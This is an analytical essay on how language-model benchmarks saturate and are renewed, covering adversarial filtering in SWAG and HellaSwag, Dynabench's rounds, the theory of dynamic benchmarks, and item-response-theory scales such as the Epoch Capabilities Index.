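Building a good test takes money and skilled people, and *Dynatask* argues that the field has long invested too little in it. Crowdsourcing is fairly cheap. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* reports that ROCStories, the collection behind the Story Cloze Test, cost nearly $15,000 for about 50,000 five-sentence stories and 13,500 test cases. Workers received an average of 26 cents per story, plus 10 cents per test case.

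Experts write better questions than crowdworkers, but far fewer. The first Winograd challenge had 60 test questions, while crowdworkers produced more than half a million examples for SNLI. Humanity's Last Exam needed hundreds of contributors to reach 2,500 questions. Experts also make mistakes, as the repairs to FrontierMath showed, so checking their questions adds further delay.

Expert-written tests are difficult, but their small size limits how precisely they can compare models. If two models score about 90% on a 60-question test, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 10,000 questions, a difference of less than one point is enough. A small, difficult test can therefore show that models have improved a great deal without showing which leading model is best.

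Writing hard questions also takes more work as models improve. Kiela and colleagues report that in an earlier question-answering project, workers needed more time for each valid question that fooled the model when the model was stronger, and that people did worse on the resulting questions. Kiela and colleagues expected the work to increasingly need linguists who specialise in finding models' weaknesses.

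### How a new test makes room for gains

SWAG and its replacement, HellaSwag, show how much changing the test can affect the size of a gain. In both, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* lists scores for the same models on both.

| Accuracy (%) | SWAG (2018) | HellaSwag (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.0 | 41.7 |
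| BERT | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| RoBERTa | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| People | 88.0 | 95.6 |

RoBERTa led BERT by 3.6 points on SWAG and by 37.9 on HellaSwag. SWAG had too little room to show a large improvement, since BERT was already within two points of the human score. But HellaSwag probably exaggerates the improvement, because its wrong answers were selected to be hard for BERT to reject. BERT's lead over GPT is smaller on HellaSwag (5.6 points) than on SWAG (8.3), as expected if this selection put BERT at a disadvantage.

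HellaSwag revealed RoBERTa's advantage but is very unlikely to have caused it, because the two appeared about two months apart and RoBERTa also outscored earlier models on older tests.

Turnover makes such comparisons difficult over longer periods, because developers stop running old tests on new models, and old models often have no scores on new tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but had scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. He fitted growth curves to the record scores on five of the benchmarks, using seven to ten points for each. The best curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score. Seven to ten points are too few to show reliably when a benchmark will saturate.

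Benchmarks can also steer what researchers build. For example, several groups generated extra training examples for WNLI, the pronoun puzzles in GLUE. The benchmark drove a gain, but only on one narrow kind of puzzle.

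## Must benchmarks be updated faster than models overfit them?

Language benchmarks need regular replacement, mainly because models reach the top of the scale and test questions leak onto the web. Overfitting by researchers matters much less. Replacing old questions with ones that current models get wrong gives models room to improve for a while, but it makes scores harder to interpret, because they then depend on which model the writers tested their questions against.

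The argument for constant renewal, which Nie and colleagues and Kiela and colleagues make in similar forms, has four premises:

1. A fixed test eventually stops showing which models are better.
2. It stops because models overfit to it.
3. Questions collected against current models stay hard.
4. Scores on those questions measure real ability.

If all four are true, researchers should keep collecting adversarial data, and do so faster than models can adapt to it.

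### Saturation without overfitting

The leading models' scores are close together on many widely used benchmarks within two years, which is good evidence that fixed tests stop being informative. But this can happen without overfitting. On SQuAD, XLNet was about level with the human average on both the original test and new questions about Wikipedia articles. Any overfitting to the old questions had not put it behind people on the new ones, yet neither set left it room to improve on the human score.

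How to update a saturated benchmark depends on why models score well on it. If they have overfitted, new questions of the same difficulty will fix the test. If they have learned to answer that kind of question, the new ones will be saturated as soon as they appear, and only harder questions will help. Replications found almost no adaptive overfitting in the fine-tuned models of 2016 to 2020, so the claim that models overfit benchmarks is mostly false for them. It is closer to the truth for models trained on web text that includes the test questions.

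This weakens the argument but leaves a separate case for renewing benchmarks, which is that scores need room to improve. Kiela and colleagues, who built the Dynabench platform, seem to accept this. Their documentation, which Bowman and Dahl quote, lists saturation, artifacts and overfitting as separate problems.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

SWAG was an early attempt to make a dataset difficult automatically. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. In one, a woman on stage takes a seat at a piano, and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, took the correct endings from real captions. They wanted wrong endings that a model couldn't reject by their style alone, and produced them by adversarial filtering:

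1. A small language model writes 1,023 endings for each caption.
2. The researchers randomly assign 80% of the captions to a training set and the rest to a test set. They train a filter to tell real endings from generated ones by stylistic features such as length and word choice.
3. In the test set, they replace generated endings that the filter easily rejects with ones it finds more convincing.
4. They repeat this with new random splits until the filter does little better than guessing.
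5. Crowdworkers check the results, and the researchers drop generated endings that the workers call gibberish or prefer to the real one.

The dataset has 113,000 questions. People answered 88% correctly and the best models less than 60%. About two months later, BERT scored 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated in *HellaSwag* why models had mastered SWAG so quickly. BERT scored 86.7% on the development questions. It still scored 74.8% when they removed the captions and retrained it on the endings alone. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions. BERT had largely learned to recognise machine-written text from clues that the original filters were too weak to detect.

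Reducing BERT's accuracy to near chance required a better text generator as well as a stronger filter. When BERT was used to filter endings from SWAG's generator, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because all the endings were too easy to spot. On endings written by GPT, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Length mattered, because with about three sentences of context and two-sentence endings, people could easily spot the nonsense but BERT could not. On the finished test, people scored about twice as high as BERT. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks must "evolve together with the evolving state-of-the-art". They suggested that once models solved HellaSwag, researchers should use the best models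 available to build another dataset in the same format.

They also extrapolated from existing models and estimated that human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of pretraining on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. On Zellers and colleagues' leaderboard, BERT's score is dated 19 May 2019. By 25 July, RoBERTa had reached 85.2%, closing almost four-fifths of the gap between BERT and humans. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023. The leaderboard shows almost no progress between the RoBERTa and GPT-4 results, but it is incomplete because most researchers tested their models on the public validation set instead.

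The weakness that ended SWAG also affects HellaSwag. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context from HellaSwag questions or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", and about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. When choosing among the four endings, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was right 92% of the time with the context and 70% without it. The accuracy of OLMo 2 at the same size fell from 86% to 50%.

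The wrong endings explain much of this. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 validation questions, and it found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of them. One recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Such endings passed the filter in 2019 because BERT could not reject them, but later models can. Recognising nonsense may take some common sense, but a correct answer without the context doesn't show that the model worked out what would happen next, which is what HellaSwag was designed to test.

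Adversarial filtering therefore makes questions hard for the model used as the filter and for models that are no better. On HellaSwag, most of that difficulty disappeared within about two months. The third premise holds only if benchmark builders run a new round of filtering for each new generation of models.

### Dynabench

Dynabench was meant to make those new rounds routine by opening Adversarial NLI's method of collecting examples to other tasks and researchers. The website launched with four tasks. Its main measure is the validated error rate, the share of all examples that fooled the model and that people confirmed as valid.

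| Task | Rounds by 2021 | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues take these rates as clear evidence that language processing is "far from solved". The rates show that determined people could find many mistakes, but not how often the models fail in ordinary use. They also depend on the writers' skill. Kiela and colleagues expect expert linguists to fool models more often than crowdworkers do, so a rising error rate could mean worse models or better writers. They warn against comparing the tasks, which used different models and interfaces. The inference figure is also hard to reconcile with the rates of 8–18% that Nie and colleagues reported for the three rounds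 of Adversarial NLI, which supply nearly all of the examples, so the two papers probably count attempts differently.

The hate-speech task gives better evidence that the rounds improved models. Trained analysts wrote the examples, and for about half of those in the last three rounds they also made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label. The model's error rate fell over the four rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models in HateCheck's original paper. But no comparison model was trained on the same amount of ordinary data, so the gain may have come from more examples rather than adversarial ones.

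Kiela and colleagues answer several objections to their approach:

- *The examples may be unnatural.* They accept this risk and recommend mixing adversarial data with ordinary data. For sentiment, they found that asking workers to edit a real review gave more varied sentences than asking them to invent one.
- *Writers may fixate on one model's weaknesses, so that later models forget what earlier ones had learned.* They propose testing models on every past round and on good static tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight.
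- *The questions may not challenge future models.* They concede that nobody can guarantee this, but hope that a varied group of current models is a reasonable substitute. The fourth inference round used two models with different architectures.
- *Scores from different rounds aren't comparable.* They reply that researchers already accept this for the yearly machine-translation competition WMT, where nobody compares a 2016 score with one from 2014.
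- *It costs too much.* An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They argue that the extra cost could be a bargain if the dataset lasts longer.

If the answer to forgetting is to keep the old rounds and static tests, dynamic collection adds to fixed benchmarks instead of replacing them. The cost argument depends on how long the datasets last. At twice SNLI's price per example, an adversarial dataset would have to last twice as long to give the same value.

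In May 2021, Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* promised benchmarks that "won't saturate". In 2022, the company, by then called Meta, handed Dynabench to the engineering consortium MLCommons, which planned to use it to compare datasets and data-selection methods as well as models. *Dynatask* added tools for creating new tasks the same year. In a 2023 post co-written by Kiela, Contextual AI described the platform as "still going strong" and its adversarial datasets as "far from solved". But the newer projects it listed included Flores, a translation challenge, and BabyLM, which involves training models on small amounts of text. Neither depends on people fooling a model, so Dynabench was partly becoming a general host for benchmarks.

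The published rounds of Adversarial NLI did not stay hard. By 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on rounds 2 and 3 without training on them than RoBERTa had done after training on them. New rounds could still be hard, but someone would have to keep paying for them.

### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl object that an adversarial test can reward a model for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose the adversary model gets 100 of 1,000 candidate questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. The table compares the adversary model with two newer models.

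| Model | Errors on all 1,000 questions | Errors shared with the adversary | Score on the 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Model A | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 20% |

Model B is the best of the three, but model A scores 40 points higher on the test. A also gets 60 other questions wrong, but the test excludes them because the adversary answered them correctly. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl fear that this would slow progress and encourage false claims of discovery.

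The same selection also removes whole skills from the test. If the adversary is good at dates, few questions about dates remain, so a later model can be bad at dates and still score well. Kaushik and colleagues saw something like this in their question-answering experiment, where far fewer of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when".

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks. Their four criteria imply more specific demands than a call for harder questions:

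- *Validity.* A clear gain on the benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text.
- *Reliable labels.* Benchmark builders should remove disputed questions, or ask models to predict how people's answers divide.
- *Statistical power.* The test should be large enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
- *Social bias.* Separate tests should measure harmful biases, and researchers should report the results. SuperGLUE required entrants to run a test of gender bias, but most papers left out the score.

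They also see a role for occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems, to compare how hard each is to fool. This avoids favouring models that differ from a single adversary model, because people look for each system's own weaknesses.

Statistical power gets harder to achieve as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand questions are typically enough to detect the first gain, but that the second needs about a hundred times as many. That seems too high. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to

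n ∝ p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the models' average accuracy and d is the difference between them. Making d ten times smaller multiplies n by 100, but p(1 − p) also falls, from 0.157 to 0.019, so the test needs only about 12 times as many questions. The increase would approach a hundredfold only if the two models disagreed about as many questions at 98% as at 80%, which is unlikely because they make far fewer mistakes.

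The difference matters because cost is the main obstacle to large static tests. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. If 3,000 questions are enough when models score 80%, about 36,000 would be enough at 98%, costing less than $100,000 at the same rates. But adding questions would not be enough to fix existing datasets. If about 5% of MultiNLI's labels are wrong, a score of 98% on it means little, however many questions it has.

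### When researchers change the adversary

A good test should rank models in much the same order whichever model its builders used to make it difficult. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, checked this with 18 pretrained models. Bowman co-wrote the paper, but the results could have contradicted his view.

Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a method that selects difficult questions from an existing dataset. It takes an adversary model's internal representation of each question and trains many simple classifiers on random subsets. It then drops the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly and repeats the process. They filtered the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense benchmarks using each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

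Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for almost every model, so the added difficulty doesn't come only from one model's particular weaknesses. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The order of the models changed from one adversary to another, especially on the two inference datasets. Some of this reordering is probably chance, since scores on the hardest sets all fell between 35% and 45%, close enough for a few questions to change a model's rank.

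The models used as adversaries dropped in rank more consistently than chance would explain. When the researchers tested a model on a set they had filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Adversarial NLI, whose writers targeted particular models directly, shows a similar bias. On rounds 2 and 3, most models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the target, did markedly worse.

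Stronger adversaries also left more questions on which the original annotators disagreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the cause, the comparison of leading models depends on the most disputed labels in the dataset. Phang and colleagues don't reject adversarial tests, but they recommend using a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score.

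These results count against the fourth premise. A low score on an adversarial test reflects some real difficulty, but it also depends on the choice of adversary and the quality of the labels, and the score alone isn't enough to separate these effects. A later model's higher score on the same questions is more informative, particularly if that model is unrelated to the adversary.

### Does it help to repeat the rounds?

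Advocates of dynamic benchmarks hope that each round will produce a better model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2023), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied this mathematically with an idealised version of the process:

1. Developers train a model that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the current data.
2. Annotators find all the cases in the whole task that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix those errors with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds, and developers train a new model on the mixture.

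At the end, all the models vote on each answer. In the simplest case, the original data represent the task accurately and a perfect model is possible.

Suppose ε is 1%. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases. The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first model's errors. Since it can be wrong on at most 1% of this mixture, it can repeat at most 2% of those errors. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. A vote among three models fails only where at least two of them are wrong, and the same reasoning for the other two pairs gives

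error of the three-model vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²,

or 0.11%. Three rounds can thus turn a guarantee of 1% error into one about nine times better.

More rounds may add nothing, since Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can remain on the order of ε² however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data. This can happen because each model is allowed some mistakes and may make them on cases that earlier models had learned. If the mixture has 100 equal parts, for example, a model can fail one part completely and still be wrong on only 1% of the whole.

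This is a worst case, so it shows only that progress can stall. To see how often progress stalls, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on a set of small images and 50 times on SNLI. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The vote's average error never reached zero in around 20 rounds, and simulations that began badly tended to stay bad. The models were small, and larger ones might do better.

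Wallace and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, as their models kept improving over 20 real rounds. But their best model was wrong on about 16% of the test. At that error rate, 11ε² is 28%, which is worse than the single model, so we can infer little about their experiment from the theory. The theory is more relevant to systems that are already accurate.

Wrong labels cause trouble even earlier. Suppose a two-label task has random labels on 4% of its cases, and a model makes real mistakes on another 1%. The model will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2% of all cases. Two-thirds of its apparent errors are then noise, and the next round of data will contain many of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the noisy share exceeds ε, a substantial part of the collected data can come from these cases, which leaves later models less sensitive to the rest of the task.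 Having other people check each example, as Adversarial NLI did, reduces the problem but can't settle questions that careful people answer differently.

A more complicated design does better in theory. The organisers run three rounds and treat the resulting vote as a single model. They add that model's errors to the data and run another three rounds, then repeat this once. A final vote among the three combined models has an error on the order of ε³. If ε is 1%, that is about one in a million, ignoring constant factors, compared with one in 10,000 for the simple design. The nine rounds of model building have to run in sequence, because groups working separately might find the same weaknesses.

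Shirali and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether it leads to better models. Their theorems therefore show limits to the "virtuous cycle" that Kiela and colleagues hoped for, but don't apply to new questions that researchers use only for testing.

### Renewal by the calendar

Organisers can also replace questions on a schedule, without looking for ones that a particular model gets wrong. WMT and the SemEval series of language-understanding competitions have published new test sets for years. LiveBench regularly replaces the questions it uses to test large language models.

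A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, so this approach deals directly with contamination. It also avoids the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found, because no model helps to choose the questions. But it creates headroom only if the new questions are harder. Fresh questions also don't guarantee that a benchmark can separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues found the top five models on LiveBench almost tied, well below a perfect score.

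How often a benchmark's questions need replacing depends on whether the problem is overfitting, contamination or lack of headroom. SQuAD's private test set showed little sign of overfitting after almost four years of heavy use, so overfitting gave no urgent reason to replace it. A public test of web-trained models may be contaminated as soon as developers collect text for the next model, which could be within months. Headroom shrinks as fast as models improve, even if the test is kept secret.

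Scheduled renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. Scores from different editions are comparable only if researchers run the same models on both or show that the editions are equally difficult. Older models are less likely to still be available to run.

### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who helped develop the theory of dynamic benchmarks, gives a reason to keep fixed tests for longer. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the scores. Accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but rankings have been much more stable, at least for image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet.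 The ranking was also the same when researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset they built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise be as different as they could make it.

If rankings are what matter, moderate overfitting is a weak reason to discard a test, since every score can be too high while the best model still comes first. Adversarial filtering looks worse by this standard because it leaves more room for improvement but makes rankings less stable. Phang and colleagues found that the new order depends on which model is used to filter the examples. But Hardt's argument doesn't justify keeping a saturated test, where the order of the leading models is largely luck.

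Hardt thinks rankings have become less reliable for language models because models are unequally prepared, as when a weaker model has had more practice on similar questions, and because many tasks are combined into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A ranks first by average position, with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are added that come last on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third, A's average position becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67. B now ranks ahead of A, although neither model has changed.

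Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. His remedy for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. In the 61-model study he co-wrote, this made rankings agree much better. The method would let researchers keep some tests that now look unreliable, but only for models whose developers let outsiders fine-tune them.

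## Can better models be told apart from changed tests?

Researchers can tell improvements in models apart from changes in tests if enough models have been evaluated on both the old tests and the new ones. Studies that make this comparison find that the best models have improved steadily since 2023, even as new tests have become harder. Extra computation in training may account for about half of that improvement, though the estimate is rough. In late 2025, the hardest tests were still too hard for the best models, but by June 2026 one of those tests no longer was.

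### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a statistical method that exam researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. From the pattern of results, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. For whole benchmarks, the basic formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the test and α the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

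σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Scores change quickly around that point and level off near 0% and 100%.

Suppose an old model has an ability of 1 and a new model has an ability of 2. Both take an old test of difficulty 0 and a harder test of difficulty 2, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Old test (D = 0) | Harder test (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
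| Old model (C = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| New model (C = 2) | 88% | 50% |

If researchers switch to the harder test when the new model comes out, the headline score falls from 73% to 50%, even though ability has risen by one unit. If they run both models on each test, the same improvement looks bigger on the harder one, at 23 points compared with 15 on the old one.

Scores near the top measure ability less precisely because the curve flattens there. With a slope of 1, a one-point error in the score shifts the estimated ability by 0.04 units at 50% and by 0.21 units at 95%. In the toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a 95% score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 also measures ability about five times less precisely than a 50% score.

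### Why some models must take both tests

A score depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a test's difficulty. If the old model had taken only the old test and the new model only the new one, their scores of 73% and 50% would put the old model one unit above its test and the new model level with its own. The new model would be worse if the tests were equally hard, but better if the new test were more than one unit harder. The new model's 88% on the old test shows that the new test is two units harder, so the new model is better. In practice, the slopes are also unknown and every score is noisy, so linking two tests reliably requires many models that have taken both.

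In 2026, the website Globaïa had to switch to a different index for its chart of leading models since 2023. The chart had used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but version 5 of that index re-scored only the newest models, leaving the older ones without scores on the new scale.

Even a well-linked scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. *BRIDGE* (2026) ties its scale to how long people take to complete each task, which gives the scale a meaning.

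### Which tests still separated strong models in 2021?

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied the method to single questions from 29 English datasets. They used 18 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and recorded each model's answers at five stages of fine-tuning. Their formula allows for guessing:

p = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(α(C − D)),

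where p is the chance of a correct answer and γ is the chance that even a very weak model gets the question right.

They then measured how steep each question's curve was at the ability of the best model, ALBERT. Where the curve is steep, a slightly better model should be noticeably more likely to answer correctly, but where it is flat, the question can't be used to detect the improvement. To compare datasets, they ranked each dataset's questions by steepness and took the value three-quarters of the way up. The table shows the three datasets that scored highest and the three they identified as saturated.

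| Dataset | What it tests | RoBERTa (%) | People (%) | Able to separate better models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Tracking who or what a passage refers to | 78.7 | 93.0 | Yes |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 84.1 | 95.6 | Yes |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 55.9 | 75.8 | Yes |
| SNLI | Inference | 92.7 | – | Hardly |
| MultiNLI | Inference | 89.7 | 92.0 | Hardly |
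| CB | Inference about a writer's commitment | 90.5 | 95.8 | Hardly |

The gap between RoBERTa's scores and people's was a poor guide to which datasets could separate better models, with a correlation of only 0.21 across the 22 datasets that had human scores. Having many hard questions wasn't enough either, since Adversarial NLI had many but was not among the top three datasets for separating better models. A question that every model fails can't help separate them, and about 16% of the questions in NewsQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, were of this kind.

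The scale has few models at its strong end, because 12 of the 18 were small versions of RoBERTa trained on at most a billion words. But when Vania and colleagues refitted the formula without RoBERTa, ALBERT and another strong model, the datasets' results barely changed (they had a correlation of 0.96 with the original results).

The method also doesn't show whether a question is hard because it tests the intended skill. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 20 hardest all had the rarer answer, "no", and 19 of the 20 easiest had the answer "yes". HellaSwag came out as one of the best tests, but later work found that models can answer many of its questions without the context. Vania and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the datasets test the intended skills.

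### Models and tests since 2023

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the simpler formula to whole benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The benchmarks include Adversarial NLI, SuperGLUE and HellaSwag, along with many tests of mathematics, programming and computer use. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

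Model ability and benchmark difficulty both rose over time. Among models that set a new record when they came out, ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). On a test with a slope of 1, a gain of that size would raise a score from 50% to 63%.

Easier tests can't explain this rise, because the fit gives each benchmark one difficulty for all models. The fit also doesn't use release dates or training computation, so the formula doesn't force newer models to rank higher. The choice of benchmarks has little effect on the overall rate. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the formula 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year.

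Ability on Ho and colleagues' scale also predicts a measure outside the benchmarks, the length of software tasks that models can complete. Other researchers had measured this length by how long the tasks take people. Ability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in its logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks with enough data.

These results are much weaker for the GLUE and SuperGLUE years. The main analysis starts in 2023 because few earlier models had scores on enough of the same tests. Adding the earlier data lowers the estimated yearly rise to 0.42 units, but Ho and colleagues trust the earlier part of the series less.

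### How much of the rise is extra computation?

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computation or by using the same computation better. Ho and colleagues separate the two with

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k is how much ability extra computation buys, and b is everything else that affects ability. They estimate k from families of models that developers trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, b should be constant, so differences in ability should come from computation. Subtracting k ln F from the ability of each leading model then gives its b. If b rises by Δb a year, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls each year by a factor of

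e^(Δb / k).

Three families, all from Meta, had enough data. On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell about sixfold each year. The last column below compares each family's estimate with the overall rise of 0.55 units.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly fall in computation needed | b's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
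| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× | 73% |

By the average figures, b accounts for just over half of the yearly rise, and extra training computation accounts for the rest. The fall in computation is very sensitive to k because k is in an exponent, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. The shares of the yearly rise vary less between families, but the intervals still allow either share to be anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths.

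Ho and colleagues measure algorithmic progress by the rise in b. Like other such measures, this also counts gains from better training data and from practice on benchmark-like questions. It also includes some gains from computation, because F counts only the computation used in training, and reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, use a great deal when answering.

Other estimates differ too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the yearly fall at roughly three- to fourfold. The essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold fall, but a commenter objected that this result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look unusually efficient by comparison.

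There may be no single correct split. The formula assumes that k is constant, meaning that a new method helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023. These are the switch to Transformers and "Chinchilla" scaling, which spends a given amount of computation on a smaller model and more text. If so, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas came from developers' growing budgets, which increased the benefits of a few old ideas. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

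### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

Epoch AI, where Ho works, publishes a regularly updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Judging by those two models, one unit on the original scale equals about 24 index points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, in mid-September 2026.

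The index's margins of error are wide for the top models. In data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, so their order is uncertain. The long-run trend is clearer. Epoch AI finds that the best score among models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

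That speed-up may not extend to language understanding. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, but all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and so reward the model automatically during training. The fourth measure, which uses unusual programming tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

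The index also helps explain why some tests last longer than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, those unusual programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty but different slopes. Dividing the number of points needed by the two rates of progress gives a rough lifetime for each.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
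| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Time at 6 points a year | 5.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Time at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

A benchmark has a gentle slope if its questions range widely in difficulty. Mixing easy, medium and very hard questions should therefore make it last longer but separate similar models less sharply. Adversarial filtering may do the opposite, since it removes the easier questions and leaves a narrower range of difficulty.

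### Have models outpaced the tests?

Models had not outpaced every test by late 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated that the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath's Tier 4, was well above the ability of the best models at the time. They suspected that these estimates were too high, because few models had scored well on the newest tests and the curve relating score to ability is flat near zero. On a test with a slope of 1, a model that scores 1% is 4.6 units below the difficulty, and one that scores 3% is 3.5 units below. A difference of two percentage points, or one problem on a 50-problem test, can therefore shift the difficulty estimate by as much as two years of progress.

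The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, months before Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June. Correcting the faulty problems probably explains only about 20 points of that rise.

It is less clear whether new tests are getting harder as fast as models improve. Among the older datasets that Vania and colleagues studied, difficulty didn't seem to depend on the year of release, although they describe this as an impression. If that is right, models outpaced datasets in those years, because models improved while the typical new dataset was no harder than the last. Ho and colleagues found that difficulty rose with time, but their collection favours benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. A new benchmark that is easy on release is less likely to be included, so the trend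 may reflect Epoch AI's choice of tests more than the difficulty of the typical new test.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that developers can no longer easily show that their models lack dangerous abilities by pointing to a test the models fail. But difficult tests are still possible. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and found that the models struggled.

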